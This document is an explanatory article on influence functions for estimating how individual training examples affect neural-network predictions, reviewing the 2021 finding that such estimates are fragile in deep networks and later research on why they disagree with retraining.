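# "Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile": the 2021 finding and what later research made of it

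## How influence functions estimate the effect of a training example

Influence functions are a method for estimating how a machine-learning model would have turned out if one of its training examples had been left out. Training adjusts a model's parameters (the numbers inside it) to fit the training data, so each prediction depends to some degree on each example. Researchers use influence estimates to trace a wrong prediction back to the data behind it, or to find mislabelled examples. The method is accurate for simple statistical models, but its accuracy for deep neural networks is disputed. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020), presented at the ICLR conference in 2021, reported that the estimates often disagree with the results of retraining the network without the example.

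The direct way to measure a training example's effect is to delete it, train again and compare the two models' predictions. This is called leave-one-out retraining. Each run measures one example, so measuring all 1.2 million training images in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, would take 1.2 million runs. An influence function instead estimates each example's effect with a calculation on the model already trained.

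Influence functions come from robust statistics, the study of how much a few unusual data points can distort an estimate. Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, treated influence as essentially the first derivative of an estimator with respect to the data. Cook and Weisberg (1980), in *Characterizations of an empirical influence function for detecting influential cases in regression*, applied it to linear regression, where a few cases can matter more than the overall pattern. Their datasets were small, and one model had 10 parameters fitted to 24 observations. Koh and Liang (2017) brought the method to modern machine learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*.

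In one demonstration, Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, to predict which of 20,000 diabetic patients would be readmitted to hospital. They first removed 20 children from the data, so that three of the four remaining children were readmitted patients. The model then misclassified many children in the test set. Its coefficients did not reveal the cause, since 14 of the 127 features had larger coefficients than the one marking a patient as a child. Influence estimates for one misclassified child did reveal it, because the four training children were estimated to be 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential example.

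### The formula

Let $z_1, \dots, z_n$ be the training examples, $\theta$ the parameters, and $L(z,\theta)$ the loss, a measure of how badly the model does on example $z$. Training looks for the parameters $\hat\theta$ that minimise the average loss

$$R(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(z_i,\theta).$$

Now give one example $z$ a little extra weight $\epsilon$, so that training minimises $R(\theta) + \epsilon L(z,\theta)$ instead. The minimum moves to a new point, $\hat\theta + \Delta$. At any minimum the gradient (the vector of slopes, one for each parameter) is zero, so

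$$\nabla R(\hat\theta + \Delta) + \epsilon \nabla L(z, \hat\theta + \Delta) = 0.$$

For a small $\epsilon$ the move $\Delta$ is small too, and a first-order expansion around $\hat\theta$ is a good approximation. The term $\nabla R(\hat\theta)$ vanishes, because $\hat\theta$ was already a minimum. Dropping everything of second order in $\epsilon$ leaves $H\Delta + \epsilon \nabla L(z,\hat\theta) \approx 0$, where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $R$, which describes how sharply the training loss curves around the trained parameters. Solving for the change per unit of weight gives

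$$\frac{d\hat\theta}{d\epsilon} = -H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta).$$

Koh and Liang take this result from Cook and Weisberg's *Residuals and Influence in Regression* (1982). To get from parameters to a prediction, apply the chain rule to the loss on a test example:

$$I(z, z_{\text{test}}) = -\nabla L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta)^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla L(z,\hat\theta).$$

The training gradient is large for examples the model fits badly, so outliers carry more influence. The inverse Hessian accounts for how much the rest of the data constrains the parameters. One example can move the parameters a long way in directions that barely increase the loss on the other examples. When Koh and Liang left out the inverse Hessian for a classifier separating handwritten 1s from 7s, every training image with the same label as the test image appeared helpful, though many were actually harmful.

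Each example starts with weight $1/n$ in the average, so removing it means setting $\epsilon = -1/n$, and the predicted change in test loss is $-I(z,z_{\text{test}})/n$. The sign needs care. Basu and colleagues define $I$ in the same way but give the effect of removal as $I/n$, without the minus. Koh and Liang's version is the correct one. (The slip is probably confined to the text, because the same error in the computation would tend to turn good agreement with retraining into strongly negative correlations.)

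### A worked example

Suppose ten numbers have a mean of 3 and one of them is 12. Fitting a single parameter $\theta$ by minimising the average of $\tfrac12(\theta - x)^2$ over these numbers gives their mean, $\hat\theta = 3$. The curvature is 1 and the gradient of the loss on the number 12 is $3 - 12 = -9$, so the influence of the 12 on the parameter is $-(1)^{-1}(-9) = 9$. The estimated change in the parameter from removing the 12 is therefore $-9/10 = -0.9$. The actual change is $-1$, because the nine remaining numbers sum to 18 and have a mean of 2.

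The prediction is off by a tenth because the first-order formula ignores that deleting an example also removes its share of the curvature, which falls from 1 to 0.9. Dividing by 0.9 instead of 1 would have given exactly $-1$. The gap shrinks quickly as the dataset grows. With a thousand numbers, the same mean and the same outlier, the prediction is $-9/1000$ and the true change is $-9/999$.

For a test value of 0, the loss is $\tfrac12\theta^2$ and its gradient at $\theta = 3$ is 3. So $I = -3 \times 1 \times (-9) = 27$, and the predicted change in test loss is $-2.7$. The actual loss drops from 4.5 to 2, a change of $-2.5$. Two errors partly cancel. The formula understates how far the parameter moves, but it overstates how much the loss falls per unit moved because it ignores the flattening slope. With the sign as Basu and colleagues print it, the prediction would have been $+2.7$, wrongly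 implying that deleting the outlier makes the model worse.

### Flat directions, damping and weight decay

The example was easy because the curvature was 1. A model with many parameters has a different curvature in each direction, and multiplying by the inverse Hessian divides the gradient in each direction by the curvature there. If the curvature in some direction is 0.01, the formula multiplies the gradient there by $1/0.01 = 100$. A tiny, perhaps accidental component of the gradient can then dominate the estimate. If the curvature in any direction is zero, the inverse does not exist.

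The usual remedy is damping, which adds a small positive number to the curvature in every direction before inverting. With damping of 0.1, the factor of 100 shrinks to $1/0.11$, or about 9, while the factor for a direction with curvature 1 only falls from 1 to 0.91. Damping also makes negative curvatures positive, provided it is larger than the magnitude of the most negative one. However, it is mathematically the same as penalising any movement away from the trained parameters, so a damped estimate describes a model that cannot move freely in response to the deletion, and the amount of damping partly determines what is being estimated.

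Like damping, weight decay raises the curvature in every direction. It adds a penalty on large parameter values, $\lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2$, to the training loss, which raises the curvature by $2\lambda$ in each direction. But weight decay also changes the model by pulling the parameters towards zero during training, whereas damping is used only in the influence calculation after training and leaves the model unchanged.

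### What the derivation assumes

The classical case, as set out in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023), requires that the best parameters exist, that they are unique, and that training reaches them. The algebra above also needs positive curvature in every direction and a change small enough for a first-order expansion. Logistic regression with weight decay meets these conditions, or comes very close.

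Neural networks break most of these assumptions. A network with more parameters than training examples usually has many equally good solutions, so the loss has flat directions and no single optimum for the formula to follow. Engineers also stop training early, to save money or avoid overfitting, which leaves the gradient nonzero and invalidates the step that set $\nabla R(\hat\theta)$ to zero. Curvature can be negative in places. The requirement of a small change can also fail, because even the slight reweighting of one example among many can move the parameters far along a flat direction.

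The formula also requires the loss to have second derivatives. Many networks violate this condition because their units have a kink (the common ReLU unit outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive ones through unchanged). Koh and Liang tested a linear classifier whose loss has a similar kink, and the formula greatly overestimated the influence of individual examples. When they replaced the loss with a smooth approximation in the influence calculation only, the estimates closely matched the results of retraining, with a correlation of 0.95.

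### Checking an estimate against retraining

Researchers check an influence estimate by retraining the model without the example and comparing the result with the estimate. They can retrain from a cold start, which repeats the whole training run from the initial parameters, or a warm start, which continues from the trained ones. Both reach the same parameters if the optimum is unique, but in a neural network they may not. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, point to the simplest case, a quadratic loss with many minima, where gradient descent (repeated small steps downhill) ends at the minimum nearest its starting point.

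Influence functions use only local information around the trained parameters, so warm-start retraining is the more natural comparison. It also takes much less compute, and both Koh and Liang and Basu and colleagues used it for their networks. Cold-start retraining is closer to what people usually mean when they ask how a model would behave had it never seen an example. If the original training stopped early, the extra steps in a warm start improve the model whether or not an example is removed. Bae and colleagues consider this a problem with the comparison and proposed using the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF) instead, which keeps the model close to its current predictions and parameters.

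After retraining to measure the effects of some number of examples, researchers use a correlation to summarise how well the estimated effects agree with the measured ones, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Pearson correlation compares the values, while Spearman correlation compares only their rank order, so the two can differ widely. Suppose five examples have estimated effects of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 50, and measured effects of 4, 3, 2, 1 and 50. The Pearson correlation is 0.99 because of the one large value, but the Spearman correlation is exactly 0. Basu and colleagues often prefer Spearman, reasoning that most uses of influence depend on ranking the examples correctly. Neither correlation changes if every estimate is ten times too large.

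### Solvers for large models

Computing $H^{-1}$ is infeasible for a large network because the Hessian has one entry for every pair of parameters. For ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier with 25.5 million parameters, the Hessian has about 650 trillion entries.

Two shortcuts make the calculation possible. First, the formula needs only the product of $H^{-1}$ with a gradient, called the inverse-Hessian-vector product, so one can compute this once for the test example and then multiply the result by the gradient of each training example. Second, software can multiply the Hessian by a vector without writing out the matrix, using roughly as much computation as a gradient requires. Iterative solvers compute the inverse product through many such multiplications. Conjugate gradients, a standard solver, goes through the entire training set at every step. LiSSA (the Linear time Stochastic Second-Order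 Algorithm) needs only a small random sample at each step, and Koh and Liang found it significantly faster.

To approximate $H^{-1}v$, LiSSA starts from $r_0 = v$ and repeats

$$r_j = v + (I - H)\,r_{j-1},$$

where $I$ is here the identity matrix and each round uses a fresh sample to estimate $H$. With one parameter, a curvature of 0.5 and $v = 1$, the sequence runs 1, 1.5, 1.75 and on towards the right answer, 2. With a curvature of 0.01 the right answer is 100, but after 100 rounds the sequence has reached only about 64, and it needs some 460 rounds to come within one per cent. Flat directions are slow, in other words, and stopping early shrinks them much as damping would. If the curvature is negative or too large the sequence diverges, so users must also choose a damping value and rescale the loss.

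On a logistic regression with 7,840 parameters, Koh and Liang got accurate results by averaging ten runs of 5,000 rounds each. Grosse and colleagues note that LiSSA often needs thousands of rounds, each requiring at least as much computation as a gradient. So a poor match with retraining in a deep network may come from the solver as well as the formula.

### The first test on a neural network

Koh and Liang also tested the method on a network that broke its assumptions. They trained a convolutional network, the standard design for images, with 2,616 parameters on a tenth of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. After 500,000 steps it had not converged (another 500,000 lowered the training loss from 0.14 to 0.12) and its Hessian was not positive in every direction, so they added damping of 0.01. For a test image the network had misclassified, they removed each of the 100 most influential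 training images in turn, retraining each time for 30,000 steps starting from the trained parameters. The predicted and actual changes in loss had a Pearson correlation of 0.86.

This result was encouraging because the estimates still worked despite negative curvature and unfinished training, but the evidence was narrow. The plotted result is for one test image, though Koh and Liang report that the trend held more broadly. It covers only the training images with the largest estimated effects. The network was unusual in having fewer parameters than training images, so it had less trouble with flat directions than a network like ResNet-50, which has nearly ten thousand times as many parameters.

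## The case that influence functions fail in deep networks

Koh and Liang's success with a network of 2,616 parameters left open whether the estimates would be accurate in networks of the size people use. Basu and colleagues started with networks small enough for the Hessian to be computed exactly and worked up to ResNet-50 on ImageNet. They concluded that the estimates are fairly accurate in shallow networks and often wrong in deep ones, and that accuracy also depends on weight decay and the choice of test example.

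In most of the experiments in "Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile", the researchers trained a network, picked a test example and estimated how much each training example influenced the loss on that test example. They then took the training examples with the highest estimates, usually 40 of them, removed each in turn and retrained from a warm start. They scored the estimates by the correlation between the estimated and measured changes in test loss.

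### Iris: networks with an exact Hessian

The Iris dataset contains four measurements for each of 150 flowers from three species. A tiny network can classify them, so Basu and colleagues could invert the full Hessian without an iterative solver. Any mismatch therefore had to come from the formula or the retraining. They trained for 60,000 passes through the data and retrained for 7,500.

The Spearman correlation between estimated and measured effects was 0.97 with weight decay, which penalises large parameters, and 0.508 without it. So influence functions can give poor estimates even for a very small network if it is trained without such a penalty.

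Widening the network, which means putting more units in each layer, also lowered the correlation, from 0.82 at 8 units to 0.56 at 50. A network with a single hidden layer has 67 parameters at the smaller width, fewer than the number of flowers, and 403 at the larger, well over twice the number of flowers. This fits the worry that surplus parameters create flat directions.

Adding layers also lowered the correlation. This happened with both ReLU and tanh units, and tanh is smooth, so ReLU's missing second derivatives cannot be the whole explanation. Basu and colleagues also compared the size of the parameter change that the formula predicts with the size of the change after retraining. The two agreed less in deeper networks, so some of the error arises before the test example enters the calculation.

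As the networks got deeper, the curvature in the steepest direction rose. In one comparison, raising the weight decay from 0.03 to 0.075 reduced this curvature substantially and lifted the Spearman correlation from 0.47 to 0.72. The penalty itself adds curvature, so the reduction presumably comes from training settling on a different solution, with smaller parameters. Because the experiment changed the curvature and the solution together, it doesn't establish that steep curvature causes the errors. The formula divides by the curvature, so a steep direction causes no error as long as its steepness stays constant while the parameters move. Errors come from curvature that changes as the parameters move or is close to zero, and the largest curvature doesn't directly measure either.

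Finally, "Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile" repeats the Iris estimates with a stochastic solver of the kind that large networks require. The correlations were only slightly lower than with the exact Hessian, so the solver was a minor source of error at this scale. This is weak evidence about ResNet-50, which has tens of thousands of times as many parameters and needs hand-picked damping and scaling values.

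### A small network on handwritten digits

Basu and colleagues next tested the small MNIST network that Koh and Liang had used, with the same numbers of training and retraining steps. With weight decay of 0.001, the estimates for the most influential training images agreed well with retraining, as they had in 2017. Pooling the results for eight test images, chosen to range from the highest loss to fairly low losses, gave a Pearson correlation of 0.91 and a Spearman correlation of 0.78.

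However, the agreement depended on the images tested and the amount of weight decay. Correlations were much lower for training images around the 30th percentile of influence than for those at the top. Without weight decay, the estimates were poor for both groups and for every test image. Correlations also began to fall when weight decay exceeded 0.01. Even with weight decay and the most influential training images, the Spearman correlation ranged from 0.92 for one test image to 0.38 for another.

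The result at the 30th percentile is weaker evidence against influence functions than it looks. Those images have small estimated effects that differ little from one another, so random variation between retraining runs can be larger than the differences. If the true effects in the top group had a standard deviation of 10 and the retraining noise had one of 5, perfect estimates would have a correlation of 0.89 with the measured effects. If the true effects had a standard deviation of only 1, with the same noise, the correlation would be 0.20. The result also matters less in practice because people who use influence functions care mostly about the top of the ranking.

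The spread across test images is harder to dismiss, because it appears among the most influential examples in the setting where the method works best. Someone investigating a single wrong prediction needs an accurate estimate for that prediction, which a good average over test images does not guarantee.

### Larger networks

The main comparison covers six networks on MNIST and five on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. For each network, Basu and colleagues used the test image with the highest loss and one with the median loss. They removed the 40 training images with the highest estimated influence and retrained each time for 6 per cent of the original number of steps. Where they used weight decay, they set it to 0.001 for every network.

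The table gives their results for four networks, with the Pearson correlation before the slash and the Spearman correlation after it. LeNet is an early convolutional network with about 44,000 parameters here, and VGG13 is much larger, with 13 layers. The small network has no CIFAR-10 result because it classified those images too poorly.

| Dataset and network | Highest-loss image, with weight decay | Median-loss image, with weight decay | Highest-loss image, no weight decay |
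|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small CNN | 0.95 / 0.87 | 0.92 / 0.82 | 0.41 / 0.35 |
| MNIST, LeNet | 0.83 / 0.51 | 0.28 / 0.29 | 0.18 / 0.12 |
| MNIST, VGG13 | 0.34 / 0.44 | 0.29 / 0.18 | 0.38 / 0.31 |
| MNIST, ResNet-50 | 0.24 / 0.22 | 0.29 / 0.19 | 0.08 / 0.13 |
| CIFAR-10, LeNet | 0.81 / 0.69 | 0.45 / 0.46 | 0.19 / 0.09 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG13 | 0.67 / 0.63 | 0.66 / 0.63 | 0.79 / 0.73 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 0.46 / 0.36 | 0.24 / 0.09 | 0.32 / 0.14 |

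The MNIST rows are the best evidence that the method fails in deep networks. The drop from 0.95 for the small network to 0.24 for ResNet-50 is far too large to be chance, even with 40 points. The test also favored the method in one respect, because it used the most influential training images, for which the small network's estimates had been most reliable. If the method cannot order even these, there is little reason to trust its ordering of the rest.

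The CIFAR-10 results fit this account less well. VGG13 scored 0.67 with weight decay, twice its MNIST score, and higher still without it. ResNet-18 and VGG14, which the table omits, also did better without weight decay. These three of the five networks contradict any simple rule that weight decay improves the estimates, although each gain is small enough that it could be chance. LeNet's drop from 0.81 to 0.19 without weight decay is too large to be chance. Weight decay seems to have mattered a great deal for some networks and had no clear benefit for others.

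The small samples make other comparisons uncertain as well. With 40 points, a correlation of 0.46 has a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.17 to 0.67. Two test images per network are also very few, because the choice of image can change the result substantially. For LeNet on MNIST, switching from the highest-loss image to the median one lowered the Pearson correlation from 0.83 to 0.28, nearly as much as switching from LeNet to ResNet-50 did. Only the Iris experiments varied depth alone, since the other networks also differ in size and design.

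The correlation measures only whether the method puts its top 40 images in the right order. It does not measure whether these images matter more than 40 picked at random, although finding images that do would often be enough for someone looking for the data behind a prediction. It also cannot detect an important image that the method ranked too low to be included in the test.

Basu and colleagues say they do not know why the scores vary so much between networks. They conjecture that the shape of the loss around the trained parameters differs across networks and datasets, and that each network may need its own weight decay. Their smaller experiments offer some support for the second idea, since the small MNIST network did worse with weight decay above 0.01, while a deeper network improved up to 0.075. If the idea is right, ResNet-50's poor scores are partly due to the fixed weight decay of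 0.001. Tuning the weight decay for each network would have tested this.

They also attribute the better CIFAR-10 results to less over-parameterisation, meaning fewer parameters relative to the difficulty of the task than on MNIST. But CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and the full MNIST has 60,000, so the number of parameters per image is slightly higher on CIFAR-10. The explanation therefore depends on CIFAR-10 being the harder task, and they did not measure how much of each network's capacity the task used.

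### CIFAR-100 and ImageNet

On CIFAR-100, Basu and colleagues trained ResNet-18 from several different initialisations and found that influence estimates were poor for both high-loss and median-loss test images. A pooled test gave a Pearson correlation of 0.15 and a Spearman correlation of 0.11.

For ImageNet, "Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile" used a ResNet-50 trained until its top five guesses included the right answer for 92.3 per cent of test images. It examined two randomly chosen test images, a kit fox with a high loss of 2.634 and a gila monster with a low loss of 0.081. For each one, the 50 training images with the highest estimated influence were removed one at a time, and the network was retrained after each removal for two epochs (passes through the data), about 5 per cent of the original training. The correlations between estimated influence and the actual change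 in loss were all below 0.15, which with 50 points is indistinguishable from zero.

Some of the top-ranked training images still looked sensible. Those for the kit fox included red wolves and dingoes, but also an iguana and an African elephant. Resemblance is a poor check on the method, since an image can look relevant without having affected the model much.

The retraining in the ImageNet test was unreliable too. When Basu and colleagues trained the original model for two more epochs on all the data, the loss on one test image fell by 0.679 and the loss on the other rose by 0.066. The first must be the kit fox, because the gila monster's loss was too small to fall that far. So extra training alone cut the kit fox's loss by about a quarter and raised the gila monster's by most of its original value. Removing one image out of 1.2 million should have a far smaller effect.

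A change that is the same in every retraining run would not affect the correlation, because it adds a constant to all the measurements. Changes that vary between runs lower it, and Basu and colleagues observed high variability among the measured effects. *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* (2021) also found that leave-one-out effects are extremely sensitive to the random initialisation. With enough of this noise, even perfect influence estimates would have a correlation close to zero. The ImageNet result therefore does not establish whether the estimates are accurate, though Basu and colleagues list it among the failures and call the estimates highly imprecise.

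They suggest removing groups of images instead, since a larger change is easier to detect above the noise. Their preliminary attempts were discouraging, with correlations between 0.01 and 0.21 for ResNet-18 on MNIST and between 0.01 and 0.18 on CIFAR-100. But removing a group also departs further from the small change the formula assumes, so these low correlations do not show whether the estimates for single images were wrong.

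### The defence of warm starts

All these results depend on warm-start retraining. Basu and colleagues defend it partly on the grounds that it takes less computation, but they also checked it against cold starts. The two procedures produced parameters only a small distance apart, and the influence estimates correlated to a similar degree with the effects measured by each.

This is somewhat reassuring, but it does not establish that the two procedures measure the same thing, because two sets of measurements can each have a correlation of 0.3 with the estimates and be uncorrelated with each other. The small distance between the parameters is also hard to interpret by itself. Removing a single example moves the parameters only a little, so the distance has to be compared with that movement.

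Some of the disagreement in the larger networks could also come from stopping the retraining too soon. The influence formula predicts how far the parameters will eventually move, and it predicts the largest moves in flat directions, where gradient descent is slowest. A network retrained for 6 per cent of its original steps may have covered only a fraction of that distance. A few much longer runs would have shown how much of the disagreement came from stopping early.

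### A second look at the experiments

Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, repeated versions of several of these tests and blamed much of the apparent fragility on how researchers check the estimates. On the Iris dataset, they trained each size of network 50 times and found no significant effect of width or depth on the Spearman correlation. They think the earlier trends came from too little repetition, and point out that Basu and colleagues reported no statistical tests. Bae and colleagues also found no strong relationship with depth, using a different measure of error.

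The criticism about repetition is reasonable, although Basu and colleagues did repeat some of their 2021 experiments. They tried several initialisations for the small network and LeNet on MNIST and found that the correlations varied little. They do not appear to have done the same for the Iris trends, which are the only direct evidence on depth and width.

But the new Iris experiment differed from the original. Epifano and colleagues computed influence for only the last layer and retrained only that layer. They also removed the training examples with the highest loss rather than those with the highest estimated influence. The restriction to the last layer matters most because, when the earlier layers stay fixed, an ordinary classifier's last layer amounts to a logistic regression on the features they produce, and influence functions are known to work for that kind of model. Adding earlier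 layers changes the features but does not introduce the difficulties of a deep network's loss. Such a test could easily find no effect of depth even if depth does harm the estimates for the full network.

It also leaves the role of curvature unclear. According to the text, the largest curvature rises significantly with width and depth, as in the 2021 paper, but a figure caption reports no significant difference.

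On larger datasets, their results were closer to the original ones. They trained a small fully connected network, LeNet and VGG13 on MNIST and CIFAR-10, ten times each and always with regularisation (weight decay or a Bayesian equivalent). Even with these repeated runs, only the small network on MNIST had a significant Spearman correlation, and the scores fell sharply as the number of parameters grew.

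Epifano and colleagues attribute this to the checks themselves. Among other things, they object to Spearman correlation. They show two networks that both score about 0.85, although the estimated effects follow the measured ones closely in one and deviate widely in the other. This is a good reason to distrust a high Spearman score, but it doesn't explain the low ones. The Pearson correlations in the table above are also low for the deepest networks.

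Their objection to warm starts is stronger. During retraining, the test loss settled smoothly on Iris but jumped sharply on MNIST, which they take as a sign that the network had left the minimum where training ended. The influence formula describes small movements around that minimum, so it cannot predict what happens after such a jump. They also note that one example has a weight of 1/150 on Iris but only 1/60,000 on MNIST, which makes its effect much harder to detect.

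From this they conclude that there is no evidence that explanations based on influence functions are inaccurate. That is fair for ImageNet, where retraining was too noisy to show that the estimates were wrong, and their argument casts serious doubt on the evidence from the larger MNIST networks. But the conclusion goes too far for Iris, where by their own account retraining was well behaved. They also found that regularised models got better estimates there, so a faulty retraining check is unlikely to explain the dependence on regularisation.

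## Why the estimates miss: a different question, random training or crude approximation

Researchers have given three explanations for the poor match between influence estimates and retraining in deep networks. The estimates may be good measures of something other than the effect of retraining. Training may be so random that one retraining run reveals little about the effect of one example. Or the formula may be a crude approximation of how training responds to its data. The explanations differ in the counterfactual, the alternative model against which an estimate should be judged. This could be the present model after a small adjustment, the average of many new training runs, or the same run repeated without the example.

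The choice matters even for the ten numbers in the earlier worked example, which have a mean of 3 and include a 12. Suppose training starts at 0, takes two gradient steps with a learning rate (step size) of 0.5, and stops at 2.25, short of the best value of 3. Repeating those two steps with the weight of the 12 set to zero gives 1.395, a change of −0.855. A warm start from 2.25 that runs to convergence without the 12 ends at 2, a change of −0.25, because the extra training raises the parameter while the deletion lowers it. The influence formula predicts a change of −0.975, which is 14 per cent larger than the change in the repeated run and nearly four times the change in the warm start.

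### Five sources of disagreement

Bae and colleagues split the difference between an influence estimate and cold-start retraining into five parts:

1. The warm-start gap is the difference between the results of cold-start and warm-start retraining.
2. The proximity gap comes from damping.
3. The non-convergence gap comes from the extra training that a warm start gives a model whose training stopped early.
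4. The linearization error comes from using a first-order formula for a response that is really curved.
5. The solver error comes from computing the inverse-Hessian-vector product only approximately.

They regard the first three as differences between questions and only the last two as errors. To isolate the errors, they defined the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF), a counterfactual that already includes the three gaps. Let $\theta_s$ be the parameters where training stopped and $f(\theta,x_i)$ the network's output for training input $x_i$. The PBRF for removing example $z$ is the $\theta$ that minimises

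$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} D_i\big(f(\theta,x_i),\,f(\theta_s,x_i)\big) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}L(z,\theta) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta_s\rVert^2 .$$

In the first term, $D_i$ is a Bregman divergence. It takes the loss on example $i$ as a function of the network's output $y$ and measures how far it rises above its tangent at the present output $y_s$:

$$D_i(y,y_s) = L_i(y) - L_i(y_s) - \nabla L_i(y_s)^{\top}(y-y_s).$$

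For the squared loss $\tfrac12(y-t)^2$, the label $t$ cancels and $D_i$ is $\tfrac12(y-y_s)^2$. So the first term penalises any change in the predictions on the training data, whether or not they were right, and has its minimum at $\theta_s$ even if training stopped early. The second term subtracts the loss on $z$, which cancels the effect $z$ had during training. The third term is the damping penalty, with strength $\lambda$.

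The influence estimate that Bae and colleagues used is the first-order solution of this problem, a parameter change of $(G+\lambda I)^{-1}\nabla L(z,\theta_s)/n$. Here $G$ is the Gauss-Newton Hessian,

$$G=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J_i^{\top}H_iJ_i,$$

where $J_i$ holds the derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its parameters and $H_i$ is the curvature of the loss with respect to those outputs. The full Hessian has another term, for the curvature of the network itself, and this can make it negative in some directions. $G$ has no negative curvature if the loss is convex in the outputs, as the usual losses are. It is also the exact curvature of the PBRF's first term at $\theta_s$, because $D_i$ is flat there and the network's own curvature drops out.

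For the ten numbers, with no damping, the PBRF gives a change of −1.083 and the formula gives −0.975. With a thousand numbers that have the same mean and the same outlier, the two results agree to within about 0.1 per cent. But the formula's result is still 18 per cent larger than the effect of repeating the two training steps without the 12, because the formula estimates a different quantity, however much data there is.

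Bae and colleagues deleted 20 randomly chosen training examples, one at a time, and compared the estimated changes in test loss with the results of each procedure. The table gives the correlations for networks trained on a tenth of MNIST, written as Pearson/Spearman.

| Network | PBRF | Warm start | Cold start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected (MLP) | 0.98 / 0.99 | 0.22 / 0.35 | −0.55 / 0.01 |
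| LeNet | 0.93 / 0.52 | 0.32 / 0.25 | −0.19 / 0.12 |
| AlexNet | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.51 / 0.58 | −0.16 / −0.08 |
| VGG13 | 0.98 / 0.77 | −0.28 / −0.51 | 0.45 / −0.07 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.81 / 0.76 | 0.02 / 0.09 | 0.09 / −0.06 |

Across tasks that also included regression and a small language model, the three gaps were larger than the two errors, usually by a factor of ten or more. Linearization error fell as networks got wider, and no component depended strongly on depth. Weight decay shrank all five components. Damping reduced both errors but widened the proximity gap, so more damping can bring influence estimates closer to the PBRF while moving the PBRF further from the result of retraining.

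The main objection is that agreement with the PBRF does not show that removing the data would have the predicted effect. The formula is the PBRF's first-order solution, so a high correlation confirms that the linearization and the solver work. Nobody trains a model by minimising the PBRF. Bae and colleagues accept that the PBRF need not match retraining, but reply that many uses, such as finding mislabelled examples, don't require it to. This defence is reasonable when a person can check the suspicious labels by hand, but not when the aim is to learn whether deleting some data would have prevented a behaviour.

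The low correlations with retraining also don't prove that the estimates miss because they answer a different question. With 20 points, a correlation smaller than about 0.44 can't be statistically distinguished from zero, and randomly chosen examples tend to have tiny effects that noise can hide.

### Training runs that drift apart

Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, also concluded that the estimates answer a narrower question than retraining does, but for a different reason. They proved that the formula does not need a convex loss. If the Hessian is invertible at a stationary point (where the gradient is zero), slightly reweighting one example produces a new stationary point nearby, and the formula approximates its position. However, retraining is not guaranteed to end at that point.

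The trouble is that small differences can grow during training. Take two runs with the same initial parameters and the same batches of data, one of which gives an example slightly different weight $\epsilon$. After $T$ steps, the distance between their parameters satisfies

$$\lVert\theta_{\epsilon,T}-\theta_{0,T}\rVert \le C\epsilon S\,(1+e^{2AS}),$$

where $S$ is the sum of the learning rates so far, $C$ measures how strongly the reweighting changes the gradient, and $A$ limits how fast the loss and its gradient can change. This is only an upper limit, so Schioppa and colleagues measured the distance in practice. They used BERT, a language model, which they fine-tuned to classify sentiment, and a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. In both, the distance did grow exponentially.

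They then reduced the weight of 32 training examples, one at a time, and tracked the loss on 16 test examples as training continued. For BERT, the estimates correlated well with the loss changes after a few steps, but the correlation soon fell to around zero. For the ResNet, it was never high and declined steadily. Schioppa and colleagues therefore recommend using influence functions only to predict short stretches of further training. To correct wrong predictions, they relabelled the most influential examples and took up to 50 training steps on them. For BERT, this worked much better than relabelling random examples of the same class, but for the ResNet it raised the success rate by only about 2 per cent.

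They criticise Bae and colleagues for relying on convexity. The criticism seems overstated, because the PBRF requires the loss to be convex only in the network's outputs, not in its parameters. But their experiments explain why a good local estimate can fail to predict the result of a long retraining run, even when the training involves no randomness.

### Randomness between runs

Chance affects ordinary training through the random initial parameters and the order of the data. In *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023) compared this variation with the effect of removing one example. They kept the datasets tiny so that they could examine every pair of training and test images. One dataset had 150 training images and 900 test images from three MNIST classes. For each training image, they compared 50 models trained with it and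 50 trained without it, and tested whether the difference in test loss was distinguishable from zero. Each set of 50 consisted of five late checkpoints from each of ten runs.

The effect of removing a training image usually could not be distinguished from random variation in training. For a small convolutional network with varying initial parameters, the average p-value (the probability of a difference at least this large if the image had no effect) was 0.33 on MNIST and 0.69 on CIFAR-10, well above the usual threshold of 0.05. With the initial parameters fixed and only the batches varying, the MNIST figure fell to 0.025. It rose again to 0.37 with an added layer, and to 0.79 for a vision transformer, a larger and more complex design. These figures are rough, since a well-calibrated test would average 0.5 on pure noise and two of them are higher. But the trend suggests that larger networks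 may have scored worse in the 2021 paper partly because their retraining effects were harder to measure.

A minority of pairs had a consistent effect across runs, and Nguyen and colleagues advise trusting attributions only for those. Noise does not explain all their results, because on MNIST the average influence estimates did not correlate with the average leave-one-out effects either. The average estimates did correlate with the effect of taking one extra training step on the example, a local change of the kind Schioppa and colleagues describe. The leave-one-out effects are so small, though, that even averages over 50 models are noisy.

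In *f-INE* (2025), swapping the order of two training images of the same class was enough to make the influence scores of a small MNIST network inconsistent.

In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) treat each training run as one draw from a distribution of possible models and try to predict how removing an example shifts that distribution. On this view, leave-one-out retraining is "not broken, just noisy", and a low correlation such as Basu and colleagues reported does not by itself count against influence functions. A fair test can require many training runs. If removing an example shifts the test loss by a tenth of its standard deviation between runs, the shift reaches twice its standard error only after about 800 runs with the example and 800 without it.

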